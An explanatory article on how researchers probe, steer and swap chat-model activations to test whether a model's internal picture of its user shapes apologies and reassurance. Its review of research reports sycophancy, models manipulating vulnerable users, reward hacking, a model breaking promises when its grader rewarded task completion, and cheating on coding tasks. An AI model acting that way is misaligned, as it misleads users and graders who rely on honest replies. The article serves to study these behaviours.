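# Internal representations of user traits and beliefs in conversational language models, and whether they shape reassurance and apology

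## How a chat model can hold information about its user

Conversational language models, or chat models, are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write one small piece of text at a time, based on the whole conversation so far, which usually contains many clues about the user. Researchers study whether chat models hold this information internally and whether holding it changes what they write.

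Suppose a chatbot adds invoices for 1,250, 380 and 475 dollars and gives a total of 2,005 instead of 2,105. Two users object. One writes in lower case that she is probably being stupid, but she keeps getting 2,105, the assignment is due tonight and she is freaking out. The other writes, "The total should be 2,105. Please correct it." The chatbot might give the first user two sentences of comfort before the correct total, assuring her that she was not being stupid, and give the second only a brief apology and the total. It might also send both users the same apology.

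A model could have inferred from the first message that the user is young, a student, unsure of her arithmetic and upset. The second message sounds like it came from a calm accountant, though the writer mentions neither age nor job. Even if the two replies differ, comparing them would not show whether any of this information affected the apology. In ordinary writing, comforting words tend to follow a phrase like "freaking out" whoever wrote it, and a model could reproduce that pattern without representing the user as a student. Researchers therefore look at what the model computes between reading the message and writing the reply.

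### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A chat model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. These computed numbers are the model's activations. Its parameters are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. If one copy of a model reads the anxious message and another reads the calm one, the two copies have different activations but the same parameters.

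Most current chat models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token's position to another. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both read the vector at a position and add their result back to it, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

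where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. In large models the stream can be tens of thousands of numbers wide at every token. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

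A clue early in a message can therefore influence the reply. At every layer, attention can bring information from "due tonight" to the position where the chatbot produces the first word of its apology. The network's design allows that information to be little more than the words themselves, or something more general, such as the fact that the user is a student.

A chat model's activations depend on the text it is processing, so they are not a lasting record of the user. When a chatbot product uses information from a user's earlier conversations, it generally does so by adding saved notes to that text.

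### The user model

The user model is the information about the user that a chat model's activations hold, whether or not the chat model uses it. The idea of looking for one in chatbots comes from *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), which describes how ChatGPT, advising a Portuguese speaker on formal clothes, addressed her with masculine forms until she mentioned a dress and then switched to feminine ones. Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that any program that tracked the statistics of Portuguese over a long enough stretch of text would make the same switch, so the switch alone could not establish that ChatGPT represented the user's gender.

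They also defined "user model" broadly. It could include facts such as age and nationality, the user's state of mind, and even a judgment of the user. Their example of a judgment was Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling someone, "You have not been a good user."

Definitions of "user model" vary. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, count information as part of a user model only if it also shapes the chat model's responses. The wider definition doesn't require this, which lets researchers find a user model first and then test whether it affects responses.

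### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a trait from activations. To build one for "student or not", a researcher collects a large set of conversations in which she knows which users are students. She runs each conversation through the chat model and records the vector h at one layer and one position, often the last token. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the weighted sum

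w · h + b

comes out positive for students and negative for everyone else. The chat model's own parameters stay as they were. She keeps some conversations out of the fitting and scores the probe on those, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did for several user traits. Geometrically, the weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a conversation lies.

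A probe's score means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. If 85 per cent of the users in the dataset are students, a probe that always predicts "student" already scores 85. A stricter baseline is a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters, since a probe can extract a fair amount of information even from that. Belinkov also describes a control devised by Hewitt and Liang, in which researchers train a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can predict only by memorising them. The difference between the two probes' scores is called selectivity, so a probe with 90 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 60 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of 30 points. Selectivity is one reason to prefer linear probes, because a more complex classifier may learn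 to infer the trait, in which case its accuracy reflects the classifier more than the chat model.

Belinkov adds that random labels suit properties of single words and that extending the method to whole sentences is less straightforward. User traits are even further from single words, so a more informative comparison for them is the text floor, which is how well a trait can be predicted from the wording alone, without the model's activations. A program that only counts words might identify students quite well from "assignment" and "due tonight". The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more about the user than the text does. But a linear probe can show that the model has put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

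Even a probe that beats the text floor may be tracking the topic of a message instead of its author. In their lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) compare "I have a Rolls Royce" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls Royce". A probe for the user's wealth should respond differently to the two sentences, although both mention the same car. The arithmetic case could be checked in the same way, using a message from a father whose daughter is freaking out over her homework. If a probe labels him a student, it has learned to detect talk of homework instead of whether the user is a student.

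### The trait, the inference and the revealed belief

Suppose the person who wrote the anxious message is actually a 44-year-old bookkeeper taking an evening class. Her age is the true trait, a fact about her that the model can access only through what she types.

The chat model may nonetheless process her message much as it processes messages from twenty-year-olds. If its activations place her among young users, then "about twenty" is the model's inference. That inference is wrong, but the reply could depend on it rather than on her real age. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in stating that a model's belief about its user "has no external ground truth". "Belief" here is a technical term and doesn't imply consciousness.

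The revealed belief is what the model takes to be true of the user, as shown by its answers to follow-up questions. If the bookkeeper next asks which discounts she could get on accounting software, and the chatbot lists offers for undergraduates under 25, the list reveals what it has inferred about her age, even though nobody asked about it. Choi and colleagues, who introduced the term, test what the model believes about a user's nationality by asking where to renew a driving licence. Holmov and colleagues ask the model multiple-choice questions directly about the user, and average over different orderings of the options because the order can affect the model's answer.

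Researchers cannot observe the inference directly. They estimate it from a probe's reading or from revealed beliefs, and the two can disagree. A probe's reading depends heavily on the labels used to train it. A probe trained on users' real ages learns to detect whatever in the activations correlates with real age, while one trained on the model's own answers learns to detect the model's estimate of the age. If both probes read "twenty" for the bookkeeper, the first is wrong about the bookkeeper's age, but the second may be right about the model's estimate.

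### What steering does

A probe only reads. Steering means changing activations along a chosen direction during a reply and observing what changes in the text. In its simplest form the researcher replaces the vector h at some layer with

h′ = h + αd,

where d is the direction and the number α sets the size of the push. The remaining layers then process h′ as they would any other vector. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, a common way to find d is to average the activations from two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other, and repeating the push at each new token lets it influence the whole reply. A probe's weights can also serve as the direction.

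In the arithmetic case, a researcher would leave the accountant's message unchanged, add the direction from "accountant" towards "student", and see whether the apology becomes softer. Because the message is the same, anxious wording cannot explain a softer apology. However, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several groups who found the effect fragile and very sensitive to the steering strength, α, and a strength that works in one conversation often works poorly in another. If one attempt at steering leaves the apology unchanged, the researcher may have steered too weakly or at the wrong layer.

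### How preference training works

Chat models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Preference training, often under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then turns it into an assistant. Human raters read a conversation with two candidate replies and choose the better one. From many thousands of such choices developers train a reward model, a second network that takes in a conversation and a reply and returns a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

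1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent. The chat model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

The score depends on both the reply and its context. Raters might like a warm apology after any complaint, or they might like it after the anxious message and find it cloying after the calm one. Training will pass either preference on to the model. The raters are seldom the people in the conversation. When training rewards an apology, the approval usually comes from a rater or from a reward model that imitates raters, and the student may never have been asked whether she liked it.

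Choi and colleagues argue that RLHF naturally leads models to represent their users, because replies that suit the reader score higher. This is plausible, but pretraining can have the same effect, because the next sentence of a letter or forum post is easier to predict with some idea of who is writing to whom. A model could therefore represent its user without any RLHF, so finding such a representation is not in itself evidence that the model is seeking approval.

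### Decodable, used, and used to win approval

Three claims about a user like the student need separate evidence: that the model's activations can be decoded to show she is a student, that the model uses this information when it apologises, and that it uses it to win approval. People who discuss these systems often conflate the three.

Decodability is the least demanding standard. It requires a probe that predicts the trait in conversations it was not fitted to, by a margin that the comparisons above do not explain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a representation can hold information that no later computation uses, including leftovers from earlier processing. They also warn that a linear probe can miss information present in a more complicated form, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks it.

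The model uses its information about a trait if changing that information, while keeping the text fixed, would change the reply. If the reply would stay the same, the information is an idle representation for that reply. For example, information about the student's status might not affect the apology but could still determine whether the chatbot goes on to explain how to carry the hundred.

The claim about approval concerns why information about the user affects the reply. One shop assistant may speak gently to a worried customer out of habit, and another may do so in the hope of a tip. Both respond to the worry, so showing that it affected their behavior does not distinguish them. For a chat model, the claim is that the reply depends on the model's estimate of what will please this user or grader. If that estimate changed, the apology would change too, even with the same student and the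 same message. A history of preference training does not establish this, because raters' choices may have already trained the model to apologize gently without estimating anyone's approval during the conversation.

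## Three explanations of why a chatbot apologises or reassures

Suppose the chatbot gives the anxious student a softer apology than it gives the accountant. One explanation is approval-directed tailoring, or the strategic explanation: the model uses softer words because it predicts they will win approval from this user or from whoever grades the reply. Another is conventional adaptation. The model learned from people's conversations to speak gently to someone who is upset, and it does so without estimating anyone's approval. The third is stock phrasing. Raters liked comforting words on average, so the model writes them regardless of who the user is, and the student got more of them only because a phrase like "freaking out" triggers them.

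### Approval-directed tailoring

Choi and colleagues argue that preference training rewards replies that suit the user. If so, a chatbot benefits from working out what each user wants to hear. The researchers add that an accurate user model helps a chatbot earn reward legitimately, for instance by pitching an explanation at the right level, but also helps it exploit gaps in a grader's judgment, which is known as reward hacking. A reassuring apology could earn reward in either way.

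Steinhardt (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, gives reasons to expect models to tailor their responses more as they improve. He argues that a capability that would reduce a model's training error will probably appear eventually, and that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models and datasets grow. In a long conversation, a model can infer a person's political beliefs, cultural background, fears and desires, and adapt to them, whereas in a short one it can rely only on strategies that work on the "average human". A model with more ratings to learn from can also pick up the raters' habits and blind spots.

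Steinhardt also calculates when outright deception would raise a model's average score. Suppose raters score replies from 1 to 7, giving 6 to a good honest reply, 6.5 to a deceptive reply they fail to catch and 1 to one they catch. Deception then scores higher on average than honesty only if it succeeds more than 91 per cent of the time. Misplaced comfort lowers the score far less. If a comforting sentence raises the score from 6 to 6.5 when the user wanted it and lowers it to 5.5 when the user did not, adding it increases the average score as long as the model guesses right more than half the time, so even a rough picture of the user would help.

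A model that aims for approval would not always apologise. Steinhardt suggests that raters may prefer a chatbot that reinterprets its earlier statements over one that admits an error. In his example, ChatGPT mentioned tequila's "relatively high sugar content" and then denied suggesting that tequila contains sugar.

So far the argument shows only that tailoring is rewarded, not that a model aims at approval. The best reason to think it might is that estimating approval helps in every conversation, while a habit of comforting upset students helps only with upset students. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, argue that when a model has no ready habit for a training task but can predict what would score well, reinforcement learning strengthens its general motives over its narrow ones.

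Some training experiments point the same way. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes models rewarded for pleasing simulated users. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll describes how a model learned to manipulate the most vulnerable users while treating the others normally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a late training version of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, broke a promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. That was a coding task, and none of these researchers claims to have shown that chatbots apologise strategically. Steinhardt defines deception as any misleading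 behaviour that raises reward, regardless of intent.

### Conventional adaptation

Pretraining alone could teach a model to speak gently to upset people, because people do so in its training text. When the student writes to the chatbot, this habit would produce a gentle reply. This habit requires information about her but no estimate of whether the reply will please her.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They study social sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm what users have done when asked something like "am I in the wrong?" They argue that chatbots do this because they assume the user wants validation. That assumption is often fair between people, but people who ask a machine the same question are more likely to expect objective information, and models that learned from human conversation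 don't adjust for the difference. They call this mismatch the human-AI expectation gap. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) describes a related habit in which models treat the user as a reliable source by default, which helps explain why they leave harmful beliefs unchallenged.

The expectation gap is some evidence against the strategic explanation. A model that chose replies to please chatbot users should have learned that many of them want information, and should comfort them less than a friend would. But the gap is not enough to reject the explanation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they expect may differ from what they prefer, and a user who asks for analysis may still rate comfort higher. Cheng and colleagues also measured only people's expectations and the models' assumptions, and inferred that the training conversations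 connect the two.

Steinhardt notes that sycophancy also appears in models that have had no preference training, so training for approval cannot be its only source. He suggests that models learn to echo views from people online, who tend to talk with like-minded people, though he finds this puzzling given how much people online also disagree.

Preference training could then strengthen the habit without turning it into a strategy. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward mainly reinforces whatever computation led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up trash becomes better at recognising trash and going after it, but need not come to value the reward. By the same reasoning, if raters reward gentle replies to upset users, the model becomes better at recognising upset users and replying gently.

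### Stock phrasing

In the pure form of this explanation, a model's apologies and reassurances don't depend at all on what it has inferred about the user. Nobody seems to defend that version, but there is a reasonable case for it. Across many thousands of comparisons, a reward model will learn that certain phrases do slightly better almost everywhere. "I apologise for the confusion" is only five words long, rarely offends anyone and requires no knowledge of the reader. Steinhardt's argument about short exchanges also supports this explanation, since a user who reports a wrong total has often written only a line or two. The model might infer a good deal about the student, use it to explain the arithmetic at her level, and still open with the same apology it gives everyone.

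Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, come closest to holding this view. People tend to rate chatbots' empathic messages above those that humans write, and the paper's explanation is that the models have learned a "well-liked template". To find it, the researchers labelled the parts of each message with ten tactics, such as advice or validation, and wrote the tactics down in order as a string of letters. The template is a regular expression, a formula that matches patterns in strings. It begins

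X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

where X is an expression of emotion ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), P a paraphrase of what the user wrote, V validation of the user's feelings, E encouragement, A advice and I information. A question mark makes an item optional, and a plus sign means one or more items from the brackets, in any order. A reply to the student would fit if it expressed sympathy, restated her problem, assured her that anyone would be stressed and then recommended a short break.

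The full template, which then alternates comfort with advice, matched 83 to 90 per cent of the replies that three models wrote to 101 Reddit posts seeking support, compared with 40 per cent of the replies from people with a background in psychology. In a second study, which used 1,000 posts, it matched 60 to 83 per cent of the replies from three newer models and 6 per cent of the replies from Reddit users.

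These replies follow a strikingly uniform sequence of moves, but a paraphrase still has to draw on what the particular user wrote, and Gueorguieva and colleagues explicitly reject the comparison with "an automated voicemail message". Every post came from someone looking for support, so the study cannot show whether the models would also have comforted the accountant. The researchers also did not examine activations, so they could not tell whether the user model influenced the replies.

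The most relevant evidence on apologies comes from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), which challenged the answers of 14 models and found an explicit apology in about a third of the replies. The models maintained their original claim in 58.7 per cent of replies with an apology and 68.1 per cent of those without one, so an apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its answer. The researchers regard these apologies mainly as "social repair", a way of smoothing over the disagreement.

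Apologies that have so little to do with being wrong could be stock phrases, but they fit conventional adaptation equally well, because people also say sorry while standing their ground. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5 per cent after mild challenges to 42.4 per cent after strong ones. Models that used a stock apology at a constant rate would not show this increase, but it could occur if harsh wording triggered the apology, even if the models inferred nothing about the user.

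Other studies suggest that at least one user trait, expertise, has little effect on some of a model's replies. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's opinion made models sycophantic regardless of the expertise the user claimed. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on factual questions and found that claims of expertise or authority mattered little, while the confidence with which the user stated an opinion mattered a great deal. A model's representation of the user's expertise may therefore have little effect on whether the model agrees. It could still affect how the model apologises, which neither study set out to measure.

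### From using the user model to seeking approval

Imagine that a steering experiment succeeds, and a push towards "upset student" softens the apology to the accountant. It is tempting to conclude that the model softens its apologies to win students over. But compare the route from message to reply under each explanation:

- Stock phrasing: message → reply
- Conventional adaptation: message → user model → reply
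- Approval-directed tailoring: message → user model → expected approval → reply

Editing the user model softened the apology, which rules out pure stock phrasing, because the edit would have left stock phrasing unchanged. Both of the other explanations predict the softer apology. They differ on whether the model estimates how well the user will receive the reply, which the experiment did not test.

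The case against stock phrasing depends on what the researchers edited. Cheng and colleagues, who reduced social sycophancy by steering, warn that their steering directions may capture correlated features of language, or that an unidentified factor may lie between the model's assumption about the user and its reply. Steering towards "upset student" might also steer towards the vocabulary of distress, which could trigger a stock phrase without changing what the model had inferred about the user.

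A chatbot can nonetheless tailor its reply to a user only if its internal representation of that user affects the reply. If it comforts a student because it predicts that she in particular will like it, the choice must depend on something it has inferred about her. Researchers have to examine the right trait, because the reply could depend on her mood and not her age. If no change to the representation would alter an apology, the chatbot is not tailoring that apology to her.

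A model that chooses its replies to score well with a grader could apologise to everyone, without needing a user model, if it expected the grader to reward every apology. Its replies would look exactly like stock phrasing until its beliefs about the grader changed.

A record of earning approval does not show that a model seeks approval, either. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They point out that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of model that could score equally well in training. One pursues reward itself, another behaves well so that it will remain in use and can pursue some other goal later, and the third has a "kludge" of narrow drives and rote habits that together produce the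 same behaviour. Even the model that manipulated vulnerable users may have done so from a learned habit, without estimating during the conversation how they would rate it.

Choi and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The rule helps to identify harm, but it does not show whether the model was acting strategically or following convention. The student might endorse an apology that the model chose in order to please her, provided that the total was right. She might object to a conventional reply if the model had learned from polite people to tell an upset student that her work was fine when it was not.

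### Mixtures

All three explanations can apply to one reply. "I apologise for the error" might be a stock opening, and the assurance that the student is not stupid might be a conventional response to distress. Leaving out an explanation of carrying would be strategic if the chatbot did so because it expected a tired user to rate a shorter reply more highly.

A model's motives may also vary with the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that cheated on coding tasks to get reward but behaved as intended in chat. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary chat a model may rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users, while in tasks that resemble its training it may reason explicitly about graders. They therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input.

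Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to doubt that general approval-seeking will always displace narrower habits. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a few habits could do almost as well as a general aim. They add that pretraining still substantially influences how current models behave, so convention could explain much of their apologising and reassurance.

### What each explanation predicts

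Changing the user's wording is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) varied only how certain the user sounded and found that six models shifted towards the user's position. The facts stayed the same, so new information cannot explain the shift. But a more certain tone could change the model's representation of the user, change its estimate of what would please the user, or directly trigger different phrasing.

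Changing what the model believes about its grader is more informative, because it targets expected approval. Announcing a new grader is not enough, since people become more formal when a supervisor is listening, and a model that follows human convention may do the same. A better test gives the grader an arbitrary preference. One copy of the model might learn that its grader rewards apologies that begin with the corrected figure, and another that its grader rewards apologies that end with it. Convention favours neither order, so if each copy follows its grader's preference, the model is probably responding to what it expects the grader to reward.

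Højmark and colleagues used similarly neutral choices in code, such as single or double quotation marks. They instilled the beliefs by training the models further on invented documents, since a model that reads about a grader's preferences in a prompt may not believe them or may recognise that it is being tested. Early experiments still ran into a problem. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model might learn that graders like a certain apology and conclude that users like it too.

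Their solution was to give the grader and another party opposite preferences in one copy of the model, and to swap the preferences in a second copy. Applied to apologies, the measure would be

gap = R(grader wants the figure first, users want it last) − R(grader wants it last, users want it first),

where R is the share of apologies that begin with the figure. Højmark and colleagues convert the two rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that rates near 0 or 100 per cent do not hide an effect. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with users. Siding with users could be approval-seeking or ordinary helpfulness. To tell these apart, researchers could keep the user's wishes the same and change only whether the model expects her to rate the reply.

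The table gives the predictions for each explanation in its pure form. The last column assumes that the user and her wishes stay the same.

| Explanation | The user's wording changes | Researchers edit only the internal user model | The model believes a different party is judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed tailoring | The reply changes if the new wording alters the model's estimate of what will win approval. | The reply changes if the edit alters that estimate. It stays the same if the model is aiming at a grader who likes every apology. | The reply follows the new judge's tastes, including arbitrary ones, wherever they differ from the old judge's. |
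| Conventional adaptation | The reply changes if the new wording suggests a different kind of user or a different mood. | The reply changes to suit the user that the edited activations describe. | The reply may become more formal for a new audience, but it does not follow the judge's arbitrary tastes. |
| Stock phrasing | The reply changes only if the new words trigger a different stock phrase. | The reply stays the same. | The reply stays the same. |

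## How to test whether the model uses what it encodes about the user

A linear probe can show that a chat model's activations represent the anxious student as upset, but the model may not use that information when it apologizes to her. Researchers learned to separate what a model encodes from what it uses by studying grammar in older, smaller language models, where they could make a piece of information useless for a task and then check whether a probe still found it.

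In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences from these networks with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They did barely better, at 80 to 83 per cent, on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

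A chat model could likewise encode information about the user that it no longer uses. If it learns in pretraining to infer a writer's mood, it may keep doing so even after preference training has taught it to give everyone the same apology.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information by deleting it and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. They worked with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A probe was 85 per cent accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. But deleting this information from BERT's last layer barely changed its accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Deleting the part of speech (noum, verb and so on), which a probe read with 92 per cent accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1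 to 61.9 per cent. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much the deletion harmed word prediction, although six is a small number for a correlation.

A model can also encode information in places where it doesn't use it. *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, by Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, examines how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. Probes can read whether the subject is singular or plural from every word in the sentence, but BERT used that information only at the subject and the words that agree with it. A probe for the student's mood might likewise succeed at the last token of her message while the apology depends on activations elsewhere.

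### Removing the information

Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, works in rounds. To apply it to the student's mood, a researcher would train a linear probe for "upset" and then subtract from every vector h its component along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

That probe now gives the same reading for every conversation. A new probe may still find the mood along another direction, so she trains one, subtracts that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then she has the chat model generate its replies from the edited vectors. If mood had been influencing the apologies, upset and calm users should now get more similar ones.

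Subtracting directions can damage the model whatever they represent. In the most extreme case, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions to erase the grammatical role of each word. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 7, but removing 738 random directions also reduced it to 12. The comparison was much more convincing for parts of speech, where the targeted deletion reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 90.

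The researchers also checked whether they had deleted more than they intended. They gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step to use them. Accuracy recovered completely for parts of speech but only to 74 per cent for grammatical roles, so deleting the roles had also removed other information.

An unchanged reply is harder to interpret than a changed one, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild what was removed. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A chat model could likewise recover the information through attention in later layers, since "freaking out" is still in the student's message.

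### Steering along a direction

Steering changes the model's representation of the user's mood rather than removing it, which allows a more specific prediction. If the model uses that representation when it apologises, steering towards "upset" should make apologies more frequent, steering equally far in the opposite direction should make them rarer, and weaker steering should have a smaller effect. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce this pattern.

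*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* describes an experiment with this structure. After Llama-2-13b-chat, now an old model, correctly answered 1,000 school maths problems, a user insisted on a wrong answer to each. The model gave in 62 per cent of the time without steering, 97 per cent when steered towards an educated user and 39 per cent when steered towards an uneducated one. Steering by the same amount in a random direction had no effect.

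Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the reply, but it may not show that the direction does so in ordinary use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that an edit may push activations to values they never reach naturally, and so activate pathways the network never otherwise uses. If it takes a very large push towards "upset" to soften the accountant's apology, the student's actual distress may be far too weak to have the same effect.

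The same edit to a model's internal representations can also have different effects at different points in a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that editing along one direction in an empty prompt biased a model towards answering as if every question were factual. The same edit had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras, but not after one about consciousness. Apologies usually come several messages into a conversation, so researchers need to test their edits at that point and not on an isolated request.

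### Swapping activations between matched conversations

Swapping avoids the problem of unnatural values by copying them from a real conversation. The researcher writes two conversations that are alike except for the user's mood, for example by changing "I'm freaking out here" to "I'm checking this here". She then proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the chat model on the calm conversation and saves its activations at one layer and position, such as the last token of the user's message.
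2. She runs the model on the upset conversation and, when it reaches that layer and position, replaces its activations with the saved ones.
3. She lets the model write its reply, repeats this for many pairs and counts the apologies.

How much she swaps matters a great deal. If she replaced the residual stream at every position, the later layers would have nothing left of the upset conversation to work with, and the next word would simply be the one the calm conversation would have produced. Swapping one whole vector is more informative, but that vector may carry the user's vocabulary as well as her mood. A narrower swap changes only the component along one direction v, scaled to length 1:

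h′ = h(upset) + (v · h(calm) − v · h(upset)) v

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses swaps to study how a model tracks what the characters in a story believe. A swap that carries the right information changes the model's answer from "unknown" to, for example, "beer". The paper notes that such experiments show where information flows but not what the information is. It therefore states a hypothesis about the steps of the computation, uses it to predict the output after each swap, and counts how often the model's output matches the prediction. For apologies, the hypothesis might be that mood affects the tone but not the arithmetic. Swapping the mood should then remove "don't worry" from the reply and leave the explanation of carrying unchanged.

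### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis uses swaps to estimate how much of an effect passes through a particular part of the model. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models from statistics. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had earlier illustrated it with a drug that affects a disease but also gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

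Applied to the student, distressed wording takes the place of the drug and the user model takes the place of the aspirin. Let Y(wording, user model) be the share of errors after which the chatbot apologises. The wording is either upset or calm, and the user model is the one that upset or calm wording would produce. Then

total effect = Y(upset, upset) − Y(calm, calm)

natural direct effect = Y(upset, calm) − Y(calm, calm)

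natural indirect effect = Y(calm, upset) − Y(calm, calm)

The total effect compares two ordinary conversations, so measuring it requires no editing. To measure the direct effect, the researcher uses the wording from the upset conversation but holds the user model at its calm value. To measure the indirect effect, she keeps the calm wording and swaps in the user model from the upset conversation. A researcher can run the same text through a model under any condition, as Vig and colleagues point out, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

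They studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. The effect could run through a very small part of the network. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, on a different set of sentences, editing 10 of the 144 attention heads (the separate units within each layer's attention part) matched the effect of editing all of them.

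The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, because wording and user model can interact. Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did in GPT-2, and called this surprising for such a non-linear system. If the indirect effect is instead measured with the upset wording in place, as Y(upset, upset) − Y(upset, calm), adding it to the natural direct effect always gives exactly the total.

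### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot makes arithmetic errors in many matched conversations, and a researcher counts how often it apologises when the user objects.

| Wording | User model | Errors followed by an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Upset | Upset, unedited | 70% |
| Calm | Calm, unedited | 40% |
| Upset | Calm, swapped in | 52% |
| Upset | Random edit of equal size | 68% |

The total effect of distress is 70 − 40 = 30 points. Swapping in the calm user model lowers the rate from 70 to 52 per cent, so 18 of the 30 points pass through the user model. The other 12 points, from 40 to 52, are a direct effect, which includes everything that does not pass through the activations the researcher chose. They may come from distressed words that trigger stock phrases, or from information about the user that the swap did not replace, perhaps at another layer.

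The model apologises to calm users after 40 per cent of errors. Stock phrasing could explain this, but so could conventional adaptation, since people also apologise to calm people, and the swap doesn't show which explanation is right. As with steering, the 18-point difference rules out pure stock phrasing but neither of the other explanations.

The random edit slightly weakens the case. It is the same size as the swap and unrelated to mood, but it still lowers the rate by 2 points. If the swap disturbed the model equally, about 16 of the 30 points in the total effect pass through the user model, which is still just over half. If the random edit had lowered the rate to 55 per cent, disturbance could have accounted for 15 of the swap's 18 points, and the experiment would have shown very little about mood.

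The test also needs enough conversations to distinguish a real drop from chance. With 500 in each condition, and treating the conditions as independent samples, the standard error of a difference between two of these rates is about 3 points. The drop of 18 points is about six standard errors, while the drop of 2 could easily be chance. With 50 conversations in each condition, the standard error is nearly 10 points, and even the drop of 18 would be uncertain.

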